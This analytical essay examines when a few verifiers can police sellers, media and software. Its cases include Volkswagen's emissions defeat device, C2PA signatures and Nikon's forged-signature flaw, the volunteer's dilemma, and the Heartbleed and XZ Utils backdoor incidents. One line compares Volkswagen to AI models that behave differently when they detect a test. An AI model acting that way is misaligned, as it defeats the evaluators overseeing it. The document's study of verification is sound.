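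Arbel and Shapira (2019), in *Consumer Activism*, build a theory around customers who make a fuss. They call these customers "nudniks", from a Yiddish word for a pest or busybody, and describe them as a "crusading minority". Nudniks demand to see the manager, post bad reviews, write to regulators and sue over small sums. Like other people, most have not read the contract. They act after the purchase, when the seller fails to deliver what its advertising, its promises or ordinary fairness led them to expect.

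Careful buyers can also protect others by publicizing a bad term instead of just taking their business elsewhere. In 2011 Bank of America announced a $5 charge for some debit card users, which its contract allowed. Molly Katchpole, a 22-year-old customer with two part-time jobs, started an online petition and persuaded an ABC reporter to cover it. More than 300,000 people signed, and the bank dropped the charge. Closing her account would have had almost no effect on the bank.

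Arbel and Shapira's theory also offers an answer to free-riding. Complaining usually takes more time than it is worth, so few people do it. In a 2006 survey they cite, only 6 percent of shoppers who had a problem told the company. Nudniks complain anyway, out of anger or a sense of justice. Ben Edelman, a professor at Harvard Business School, pursued a Chinese restaurant over a $4 overcharge and reported it to the authorities, although his time was worth far more. The public mostly took the restaurant's side. When Arbel and Shapira had someone check five years later, the prices on the restaurant's website matched what it charged.

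These cases show that one complaint can change a company's behaviour, but not how often it does. Arbel and Shapira chose cases that became famous, and they admit that most complaints happen out of public view and that even many complaints sometimes fail to change what a seller does. Bank of America had announced its fee, so Katchpole did not have to uncover it. Complaints are less useful against harm that customers never notice, such as a clause that lets a company sell their data. Some nudniks complain about things that no one else cares about, or have unreasonable expectations. When a seller gives in to them, other buyers gain nothing.

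### Sellers who can recognise a verifier

Both kinds of pressure protect other buyers only while the seller cannot identify the people who exert it. Schwartz and Wilde illustrate this with a shop that has 100 customers, of whom 50 are experts and 50 cannot tell good items from bad. The shop would like to sell good items to the experts and bad ones, at the same price, to the others. It stocks 50 of each. The experts want all 50 good items, but the others choose blindly and want 25 of them too, so the shop runs short and annoys its experts. If it stocks 75 good items and 25 bad ones, the others want about 37 of the good ones, and it runs short again. The shop cannot reserve the good items for the experts as long as everyone buys from the same shelf.

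A car dealer has more opportunity to treat customers differently, because he talks to each one and can work out who knows what a car should cost. Schwartz and Wilde accept that careful buyers no longer protect the rest if sellers can discriminate in this way, though they saw little evidence of it in the 1970s. Arbel and Shapira are more worried, and argue that companies increasingly use customer data to predict who will complain and then look after those people individually. A company that can do this reliably can keep treating everyone else badly without drawing complaints from the customers most likely to make them.

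Volkswagen did something similar to regulators. Every new car model in the United States has to pass an emissions test, in which the car runs on rollers in a laboratory at a set pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of equipping nearly half a million diesel cars with software that recognised this test. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It switched the emission controls on fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

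Volkswagen therefore faced a check on every model and could still expect to pass. Its customers could not measure nitrogen oxides, and the cars drove well, so even habitual complainers had nothing to complain about. Schwartz and Wilde mention "credence" qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after using a product, and note that no model of comparison shopping covers them. Many buyers might have stayed even if they had known, since most of the pollution harmed other people.

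A small team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired the team to measure what diesel cars emit in normal driving, expecting American models to do well. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on public roads, including one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The software could not distinguish the researchers from ordinary drivers. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

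The university researchers exposed the discrepancy, but it took an authority with the power to stop sales to get an explanation. After the team reported its finding in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested them again and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen confessed only in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its diesel models for the following year.

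A handful of people were enough to correct Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but the risk of being caught had not deterred the company, which had been selling cars with the cheating software since the 2009 model year. Volkswagen later paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion in the United States, and the scandal cost it more than $30 billion in total. Its managers may have thought the software left almost no chance of being caught, or they may never have weighed the risk.

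Any verifier whose checks look different from ordinary use has the same problem, including people who test AI models that behave differently when they detect a test. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers it would add tests resembling normal driving, and an official said the agency would not tell them what those tests were.

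## Whether a check can tell an original from a fake: signed photographs and video

The engineers who caught Volkswagen could measure its cars' emissions, but someone looking at a photograph usually has only their eyes, which are no longer much use. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid in which people performed near chance at telling computer-generated faces from real ones, and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. Verifiers therefore need a check that doesn't depend on how a picture looks.

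The best-known candidate is a standard for attaching signed records, called Content Credentials, to media files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes it.

### How Content Credentials work

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about where a file came from, how it has changed and whether AI was involved. For example, when a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera puts a digest of the picture in a manifest, along with details such as the time and the type of device, and signs the manifest.

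An editor at her newspaper then crops and brightens the picture. This changes the digest, so the camera's manifest no longer matches the file. If the editing program supports the standard, it writes a new manifest that contains the new digest, lists the edits and identifies the photographer's file as source material, then signs it with the program's own key. Each later edit can add another manifest in the same way.

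A reader's software can check the signatures in this chain, but it cannot reliably confirm that the edited picture was derived from the original, because the two have different digests. The reader therefore has to trust the editing program's record of what it did. Apple (2026), which has built a rival system, objects that an attacker can compromise such a chain at any point and that a viewer could not detect this.

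Each signature comes with a certificate of the same type that websites use, and the checking software uses a trust list to decide which certificates to accept. The signing keys behind accepted certificates are not all equally safe. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that C2PA is defining security levels for certificates, but that there was still no guidance on how those levels should affect what readers see. Without that guidance, a reader could trust a poorly protected program as much as a well-protected camera.

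### What a valid signature shows

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the C2PA specifications: checking software can detect tampering with the signed statements and changes to certain bits of the file. The second guarantee is weak because someone could change other information in the file without failing the check. The specifications also don't guarantee that two approved checking programs will agree about the same file.

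A misleading photograph can still have a valid signature. A photographer can stage a scene with actors, or point a signing camera at a screen that displays a fake. Someone can also post a genuine signed picture of a flood with the name of the wrong town. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* stresses that C2PA was never designed to determine authenticity, and criticizes some of its advocates for suggesting otherwise.

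Photographing a screen is the easiest of these tricks. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can counter it by checking whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. Developers raised the same trick as an objection to Apple's system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). A depth check can't detect actors or false captions, which require older journalistic methods, such as phoning someone who was there.

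### What a missing signature shows

Forgers who imitate Euronews or the BBC can avoid signature checks by releasing their videos unsigned. A verifier can treat a missing signature as evidence of forgery only if genuine videos usually have one.

Let s be the share of genuine items that still carry a valid signature when they reach the viewer, and assume that no fakes carry one. A genuine item is then unsigned with probability 1 − s, so a fake is 1/(1 − s) times as likely as a genuine item to be unsigned. The last column of the table applies this ratio to a feed in which one item in a hundred is fake.

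| Genuine items that arrive signed (s) | How many times likelier an unsigned item is under "fake" | Chance that an unsigned item is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |

If only 5 percent of genuine photographs and videos are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence that an item is fake. Even if 99 percent are signed, many unsigned items can be genuine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are fake, and all the fakes are unsigned. Then 99 of the 9,900 genuine items are unsigned too, so a verifier who denounced every unsigned item would be wrong about half the time.

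Here, s is the share of genuine items that are still signed when they arrive. If cameras and publishers signed 99 percent of genuine items but half of those lost their signatures on the way, s would be 49.5 percent, and a missing signature would count for about as much as it does in the second row.

A valid signature can be strong evidence even when few genuine items are signed. Suppose only 5 percent of genuine items and one fake in 10,000 carry a valid signature. A genuine item is then 500 times as likely as a fake to carry one. Signing can therefore help a photographer prove that her picture came from a camera long before a missing signature helps anyone identify a fake.

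A single publisher could also reach a high s well before the rest of the world. If a broadcaster signed everything it released and told people so, a clip with its logo and no signature would be suspect, however few other broadcasters signed. This would apply directly to the fakes NewsGuard counted. But it works only if the verifier can get a copy that hasn't lost its signature.

### Who signs, and what gets lost

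Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support the standard. Adobe has built it into its editing software, and some image generators attach manifests to their output. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies that use the standard, and says Google has built it into its Pixel phone cameras. *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2026) reports that Sony extended its camera authenticity service from news organisations to photographers in December 2026. Photographers can now share the result of a check as a web page, but the service covers only still images, not video.

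Apple announced its own system, Reference Image, in September 2026 for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Each sensor creates its own key pair when the factory first switches it on, and never releases the private key. To take a reference image, a photographer must choose a special mode, which restarts the sensor in a state where it cannot modify the picture. The sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system can access it.

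The phone also gets a signed time record from Apple every 15 minutes on average. With the records from before and after a photograph, the photographer can show that she took it between two known times. Anyone who checked those times would discover if an old photograph of a riot was being presented as today's.

Raw sensor data has to be processed before it can be viewed as a picture. If the photographer wants a viewable reference image, the phone sends the data to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do the minimum processing and sign the result. All reference images carry the same Apple signature. The photographer can still edit her ordinary copy, but anything she erases from it remains in the reference image.

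Gregory, who has worked on such tools for human rights groups for about fifteen years, considers Reference Image the most reliable method of capture so far. But photographers have to opt in, own one of two new phones and live where the feature is available. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports launch restrictions in China and the EU. Reference Image can therefore provide strong proof for a few pictures, but for now it hardly changes what a missing signature means for the rest.

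*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip its signed credentials. A watermark hidden in the picture can lead checking software to a stored copy of the credentials. But a determined forger can often remove a watermark, and may be able to copy one from a genuine picture into a fake.

*Is Authenticity an Effective Antidote to Misinformation?* argues that this loss undermines the whole plan. While a news clip stays on the publisher's website or verified account, readers can already see where it came from by the secure connection or the account name, so a signature adds little. Readers need the signature once the clip leaves that setting, but by then it is often a screenshot or excerpt that no longer has one. The argument is persuasive about ordinary readers scrolling a feed, but weaker about professional fact-checkers,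 who can ask the photographer or publisher for the original file and test that.

### Nikon's signed pug

In August 2025 Nikon (2025) released an update for its Z6III camera that added a signing service meant to make images more credible. By 4 September the company had confirmed a fault. *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, an article on the photography site PetaPixel (2025), describes how the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

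The weakness was in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots in one picture. Horshack first used it to get a valid signature for a photograph from a camera that had no signing certificate. He then used AI to generate a picture of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an airliner. He converted it to Nikon's file format, inserted the data into a file from a second Nikon, and used multiple exposure to get his signing camera to sign the result. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen, and checking software accepted it.

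Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid, so genuine photographs lost their proof too. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service.

The revocation had little effect on people checking pictures either. The available checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked, but they didn't do so by default, so they kept accepting the picture of the flying pug unless the user changed a setting. When Horshack forced the tools to check for revocation, his pictures correctly failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make this check the default.

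One verifier, Horshack, was enough to find the fault and get a large company to act within weeks, much as the optimists would expect. But he published his trick. A forger who discovered it first would have had good reason to keep it secret, and the tools would have identified his fakes as authentic.

Apple has planned for failures of this kind. It analyses the raw data for signs that a picture didn't come from a real sensor, and can revoke fraudulent images without revealing who took them. If the pictures from one sensor drift too far from what its hardware should produce, Apple can revoke them all. Unlike the signature test, which gives a definite yes or no, this analysis gives only a probability. Apple keeps the method secret so that forgers can't design around it. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible, but it means outside verifiers have to take that part of the check on trust.

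### How people read the labels

People can misread the result of a check even when it works perfectly. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that a provenance label may draw viewers' attention to a picture's source but also encourage them to mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true. The label's wording and position affect how people read it, as does the way software presents pictures without credentials.

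Geels and colleagues (2024) gathered experimental evidence on a related case, badges showing that a social media post came from a verified source. According to the summary in *Is Authenticity an Effective Antidote to Misinformation?*, people who had received no explanation of the badges responded to them unpredictably, and even people who knew what the badges meant made serious errors of reasoning, such as trusting any message from a verified account. The results may not carry over exactly to Content Credentials, which describe a file rather than name an account, but the same mistake is tempting in both cases.

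People who share a video to show which side they are on have little reason to check its credentials, and a signature from a newspaper they dislike may make them trust the video less.

A few verifiers might protect everyone even if most readers can't understand a manifest, because specialists can read it and report what they find. But misunderstood labels give fakers a new opportunity. If readers take a tick to mean "true", someone can stage a scene, photograph it with a signing camera and use the tick to pass it off as real, without breaking any cryptography.

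### Whether trust in recordings ever depended on technology

On Rini's view, recordings can serve as a check on testimony because a viewer seems to learn from them without having to trust anybody. A camera records whatever is in front of it, including things the photographer never noticed. Once convincing fakes are common, viewers have to trust whoever supplied the recording, so Rini fears that deepfakes will weaken this check.

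Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that recordings never had this independence. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintain it, even if she doesn't know who they are. A newspaper reader likewise relies on the practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on the rules that govern it. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who wrote that people still trust photographs because "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished" where knowledge is the aim.

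Much of the support for this reply comes from the history of photography. In 1869 the New York World asked who could trust the accuracy of a photograph from then on. In 1871 Eugène Appert made a series of pictures showing atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed actors in posed scenes, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, mounted the figures on views of actual streets and sold the results as genuine, with dates and names. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'".

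Newspapers became more reliable without any new device for detecting fakes. By the late 1890s reporters had begun to define themselves by their commitment to facts, and "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, had become an insult. Newspaper photographers adopted the same attitude, though some papers went on printing composite pictures into the 1930s. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes worsen, to some degree, a practice that was already imperfect, and that recordings were never a uniquely secure source of knowledge. He would put more effort into changing how people make and share recordings, for example by shutting down forums for deepfake pornography.

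Part of his argument is now out of date. In 2023 he could point out that most deepfakes were clumsy and that good ones took skill, citing a video of Volodymyr Zelensky in which the head sat off-centre on the neck. Anyone can now make photorealistic images with easy tools. His historical argument doesn't depend on how good the fakes are, since many of Appert's customers probably couldn't tell an original from a fake either.

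Professional norms restrain only people who have a profession to lose, which is a harder problem for his view. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who alters a picture, but it can do nothing to an anonymous operator who puts the paper's logo on a fabricated report. Before relying on the norms, readers have to know whether a picture came from someone bound by them. A signature can provide that information if it is still attached when the picture reaches them.

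Another philosopher, Keith Raymond Harris, also emphasises the source. According to *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the debate, Harris concedes that a video on its own may lose its value as evidence but expects one presented by an appropriate source to keep most of it. News organisations then have to be more careful about what they broadcast.

Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, likewise argues for improving institutional backstops rather than digital ones. But every signature also depends on an institution to issue the certificate, protect the keys and admit mistakes, as Nikon had to. Tech Policy Press' *In Post Authenticity AI Age Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* adds that a certificate of authenticity is meaningless to people who distrust the certifier. A signature can therefore help a trusted newspaper show which videos are its own, but it cannot make anyone trust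 the newspaper.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fakes

The spread of fakes also helps people deny something real. A politician caught on tape can say the tape is a deepfake. Rini expects recordings to lose some of their deterrent effect because of this advantage, known as the liar's dividend.

Don Fallis, whose argument Cavedon-Taylor also summarises, explains the loss in terms of information. A video carries information about an event to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. As fakes multiply, that difference shrinks, and viewers have less reason to believe even a genuine video. Fallis compares fakes to harmless snakes that copy the stripes of the venomous coral snake. As these mimics become more common, the stripes become a less reliable sign that a snake is venomous.

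Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga use the same comparison to reach a more hopeful conclusion. If mimics took over completely, predators would ignore the stripes, which would no longer protect the mimics. Likewise, nobody gains from faking video once nobody believes video. But that limit doesn't help a person with a genuine recording, who by then couldn't convince anyone either. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also rely on other restraints, including the punishment of harmful fakes and the cost of making fakes, which has since fallen sharply.

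Signatures should make it harder to dismiss real photographs and video as fake. Gregory's colleagues began building their tools partly because people kept claiming that real footage from places such as Syria was fake. Someone who wants to dismiss a signed photograph has to allege that the photographer staged it, fooled the camera or got hold of a signing key, and others can investigate each claim. The Nikon case shows that such an allegation will sometimes be plausible.

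The same signatures could make it easier to deny a genuine recording that has none. *Is Authenticity an Effective Antidote to Misinformation?* argues that people who learn to look for signatures will also learn to treat unsigned items as false. By the calculation above, they would be partly right, and more so as signing spreads. If 99 percent of genuine recordings arrived signed, a fake would be a hundred times as likely as a genuine recording to lack a signature. The unsigned 1 percent of genuine recordings would include those made by whistleblowers who have to stay anonymous and by people with old phones. The recording of Junichi Fukuda that a reporter made on her phone in 2018 was unsigned.

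Apple's design removes one reason for leaving a picture unsigned. Every reference image carries the same signature, so an outsider cannot tell who took it or whether two images came from the same phone. But the design covers only photographs, so it does not apply to Fukuda's sound recording.

A witness with an unsigned recording can support it in other ways in court. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* reports that attempts to exploit the liar's dividend have failed in court. Courts have long experience with forgeries, and a judge can hear from both the person who made the recording and the person who denies it. Someone who comes across the same recording in a chat group usually hears only the denial.

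## Whether anybody checks: open-source software

A signed photograph protects people only if someone checks the signature. In the detection formula, the share of people who check is fixed, but free-riding can shrink that share as the audience grows. Open-source software shows what happens in practice, because millions of people could read the code and check it, but each has a reason not to.

### The volunteer's dilemma

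Suppose several companies rely on the same free program. A security review would cost $20,000 and save each of them $100,000, no matter who paid for it. Each company wants the review but would rather another one bought it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed such games, in which one volunteer can provide something for the whole group and everybody loses if nobody volunteers.

Let c be the cost of the review, b the benefit to each company and N the number of companies. If they cannot coordinate, the game has an equilibrium in which each pays with the same probability p, and paying and waiting are equally attractive. A company that pays ends up with b − c. A company that waits gets b unless all N − 1 others wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). The two options are equally good when that probability equals c/b. The chance that all N companies wait is therefore

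(1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

In the example, c/b is 0.2. With two companies, each pays with 80 percent probability, and the chance that nobody pays is 4 percent. With ten companies, each pays with 16 percent probability, and the chance that nobody pays is about 17 percent. As the group grows further, that chance approaches 20 percent. The average number of reviews stays at about 1.6, so adding users adds almost no checking. If a review costs more than it saves any single user, nobody pays for it, however much the users would save together.

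People in experiments do somewhat better than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. It explains this partly by random variation in how people choose, and it also found that some people volunteer much more readily than others. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments typically fail to confirm the prediction that a larger group is more likely to have no volunteer.

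It also helps if one member of the group can do the job more cheaply. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students play a game in which a thief could take 50 units from each of two or five victims. Any one victim could recover everybody's money by paying 25. When all victims faced the same cost, each was less likely to act in the larger group. In other groups, one victim could act for 25 while the rest had to pay 35, and the players came to rely on the one with the lower cost. At first, the lower-cost victims acted less often in the larger groups, but with practice they acted equally often in both.

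A company with good auditing tools could fill that role for a piece of software. But the students knew who had the lowest cost, whereas someone who installs a program usually doesn't know whether an expert has examined it.

### Why checking stops paying when nobody cheats

A checker whose findings everyone can use for free also has trouble earning a living. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), describe this problem in financial markets. Some traders pay for research into what an asset will return. When they buy an asset because its price is too low, they push the price up, and other traders can learn from the price what the research found. If prices revealed everything, the traders who had paid would do no better than those who hadn't, and nobody would pay. Prices would then reflect no research, and someone could profit by doing it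 again.

Grossman and Stiglitz escape this circle by adding random changes in supply, which also move the price. Other traders can then infer only part of what the researchers know, and the researchers keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs. The market settles at what they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Someone who publishes a flaw in a program has no such advantage unless somebody offers a reward, while an attacker who finds the same flaw and keeps quiet can profit from it.

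Blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many independent computers, have a similar problem. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete for a reward by adding the next block of transactions. They are also supposed to check each other's blocks without a reward, and a miner who spends time checking falls behind. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) blame this conflict for a split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

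Luu and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in 2015. Like the Munich ticket inspectors, a verifier gains nothing from checking once nobody cheats. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that no system of rewards and penalties can give everyone a stable reason to be honest all the time if checking costs anything, verifiers can report only success or failure, and honest work always passes.

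TrueBit lets people pay strangers to run large computations. Teutsch and Reitwießner, who designed it, considered paying verifiers for every check, but a verifier could collect the money without checking. They also considered paying only for errors found, but verifiers who expected no errors would not look. TrueBit therefore plants errors. A person who solves a task prepares a right and a wrong answer, and about once in a thousand tasks the system makes them submit the wrong one. A verifier who catches it wins a jackpot. Since nobody can predict which tasks contain a planted error, verifiers have a financial reason to check them all.

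Rewarding verifiers with jackpots for finding planted errors is expensive. If a check costs $1 and one task in a thousand contains a planted error, the jackpot must average at least $1,000 for a verifier to break even. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation.

Planting errors in software that people depend on also causes trouble. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, to see whether reviewers would notice. They said they had kept the flaws out of the finished program. The developers had not agreed to the test, and in April 2021 a senior Linux maintainer banned contributions from the university.

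### Systems that need only one honest checker

Some blockchain designers have tried to build systems that need only one honest checker. Computing on the main blockchain is expensive, so an optimistic rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts only the results to the main blockchain. The main blockchain accepts each result unless somebody disputes it within a set period, usually a week.

A single objector can win such a dispute because she can prove her claim. In TrueBit's version, she and the person who posted the result compare their calculations at intervals to find the stretch where they first disagree, then keep dividing that stretch until one step is left. Thirty halvings reduce a billion steps to one, and the main blockchain can run that step itself, which shows who was right. A voter who complains about a misprinted ballot has no comparable way to prove her case.

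Arbitrum, one of the two largest optimistic rollups, says that a single honest party anywhere can defeat any number of false claims in its dispute system. Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design* explains that "honest" here also means competent and willing to put in the effort. According to Arbitrum's documentation, the party also needs enough money to see the dispute through.

According to *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), a checker on Arbitrum, called a validator, must repeat the rollup's entire computation and be ready to lock up at least 3,600 units of the currency ether, worth millions of dollars. This work usually earns nothing as long as every posted result is correct. Arbitrum has opened the role to anyone, but Anchuri and colleagues point out that being allowed to check does not give people a reason to do it. Teutsch and Reitwießner go further, saying it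 is unrealistic to assume that a large public system will have one honest, diligent and unpaid participant.

As a remedy, *Looking for Attention* (Lee 2025) proposes that the system occasionally pick a validator at random and demand two numbers that only someone who had done the computation should know. A validator who doesn't answer in time pays a penalty. In Lee's model, testing less than 1 percent of the time with penalties below $1,000 is enough to keep all validators attentive. No rollup had tried this when Lee wrote.

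Another approach is to pay people for doing the computation, but without some obstacle to opening extra accounts, one operator can run it once and collect payment through many, which adds hardly any checking. Anchuri and colleagues calculate how many independent operators such payments can sustain if each runs a single account and the total reward never shrinks as accounts are added. The number cannot exceed one plus twice the ratio of the cost of an extra account to the cost of running a computer. At the default setting on Arbitrum, an extra account costs about $0.91 an hour, which supports at most two independent operators. Requiring each account to prove that it knows a record sixteen times as long raises the limit to 29.

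Rewards for catching a cheat can also go to the cheat's allies. In many designs, the cheat forfeits a deposit, and part of it goes to whoever proves the fraud. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that if only one challenger can win, the cheat may be able to report himself through a second account and recover much of the deposit. Honest challengers then bear the cost of checking and get nothing. Lee and colleagues find that sharing the reward among all successful challengers can work if the deposit is large enough to cover all their costs and the cheat's allies cannot recover too much of it.

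### Many eyes and Heartbleed

Open-source software mostly has no deposits, jackpots or attention tests. The case for trusting it rests on an observation in the programmer Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Stated more formally, the law is that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, they will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

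Raymond was writing mainly about how Linux developers fixed faults that people ran into. A user whose computer crashes knows something is wrong and has a reason to report it. A security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it, so users don't become verifiers just by using the program, and someone has to look for the flaw deliberately.

Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use to encrypt their connections. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or the site's private key. Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student, had made the mistake while contributing a new feature, and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed his work missed it too. OpenSSL released the faulty version on 14 March 2012 and the fix on 7 April 2014, so anyone could have read the faulty code for just over two years. Netcraft,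 a company that monitors the web, estimated that about half a million trusted sites were vulnerable.

Two teams then found the flaw within days of each other. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found it while going through OpenSSL's code line by line. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, came across it while improving their testing tools. Their employers paid for such work. OpenSSL itself had one full-time developer at the time. It received only about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who handled its finances.

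Heartbleed shows that software can have a vast number of users and still get very little checking. It is not evidence about deterrence, because Seggelmann wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Raymond told The New York Times that in this case there hadn't been any eyeballs. That defense makes his law conditional on enough people reading the code, and a user has no easy way to know whether they have.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

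Ten years later, a deliberate attack nearly succeeded. Its target was XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators now suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer with the power to publish new versions.

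On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines through a common remote-login program. Nobody raised the alarm until Andres Freund exposed it 34 days later, on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not their stable releases.

Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of a database, not auditing XZ Utils, when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his evidence. The Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions at once.

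One curious person stopped an operation that had taken more than two years to prepare, which gives optimists some support. Freund could investigate without anyone's permission, but only because the code was open. The backdoor's slowness gave him his only reason to look. A better-written one might have reached the stable releases, and nobody knows how many such attacks have gone unnoticed.

Reading the code in the project's public repository would not have been enough, because Jia Tan had put part of the attack only in the packaged files that distributors downloaded. Checking signatures would not have helped either, since Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer and had signed those files with a valid key.

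### Signatures that nobody could verify

Python programmers download most of their add-on packages from the Python Package Index, or PyPI. For many years, authors could upload each package with a signature made using the encryption system PGP. In May 2023, PyPI stopped accepting these signatures. Donald Stufft, one of its administrators, explained why in *Removing PGP from PyPI* (2023), drawing on an audit by the security engineer William Woodruff.

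Over the previous three years, authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 different keys. About 30 percent of the keys could not be found on the main public servers. Nearly half of the rest could not be used for a meaningful check, for example because they had expired. That left 36 percent of the keys usable. Stufft calculated that even if all the signatures had been made with those keys, they would have covered only 0.3 percent of the files uploaded in that time.

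Pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, never checked the signatures, so users had to check them by hand. If many people had tried, they would have found the missing keys long before the audit. The signatures made packages look protected, but almost nobody could check them.

In 2024 PyPI introduced a replacement, a record that ties a package to the online account or project that published it, so authors no longer have to look after a personal key. PyPI checks this record itself when an author uploads a package. This single automatic check avoids the volunteer's dilemma, but users then have to trust PyPI to carry it out.

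### Rebuilding what everyone installs

Most people install software only as a binary, a version of the source code that a program called a compiler has translated into instructions for the machine. Binaries are very hard for a person to read. Someone who controls the computer that does the translating can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source code.

An obvious check is to compile the source code again and compare the results. For a long time this didn't work, because two honest attempts usually produced different files. The compiler might record the time, for example, or process files in a different order on another machine. Since 2013 developers at Debian and elsewhere have been removing such differences so that the same source code, tools and instructions always produce an identical binary. They call this a reproducible build, and more than nine in ten Debian packages now pass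 their tests for it.

A handful of volunteers can then rebuild the packages and compare the digests with those of the packages everybody installs. This takes computer time but little human attention, so c in the volunteer's dilemma is small. A mismatch may still have an innocent cause, but anyone can repeat the comparison and investigate, so nobody has to rely on the rebuilder's reputation.

Reproducible builds can't show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read what goes into the compiler. Rebuilding XZ Utils from Jia Tan's packaged files would have reproduced the backdoor.

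### Audits by AI systems

AI systems can now do much of that reading. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. Like OpenSSL, PHP is open source, so a huge number of people have been able to read its code for decades.

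In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their software. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The PHP audits are therefore better evidence that AI systems find flaws that human readers have missed.

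Cheaper checks greatly weaken the volunteer's dilemma. If an AI system can review the program in the earlier example for $100 instead of $20,000, c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.001, and the chance that no company in a large group pays for a review falls from about 20 percent to 0.1 percent. Lower costs also weaken the verifier's dilemma, because even a small chance of finding something justifies a cheap check.

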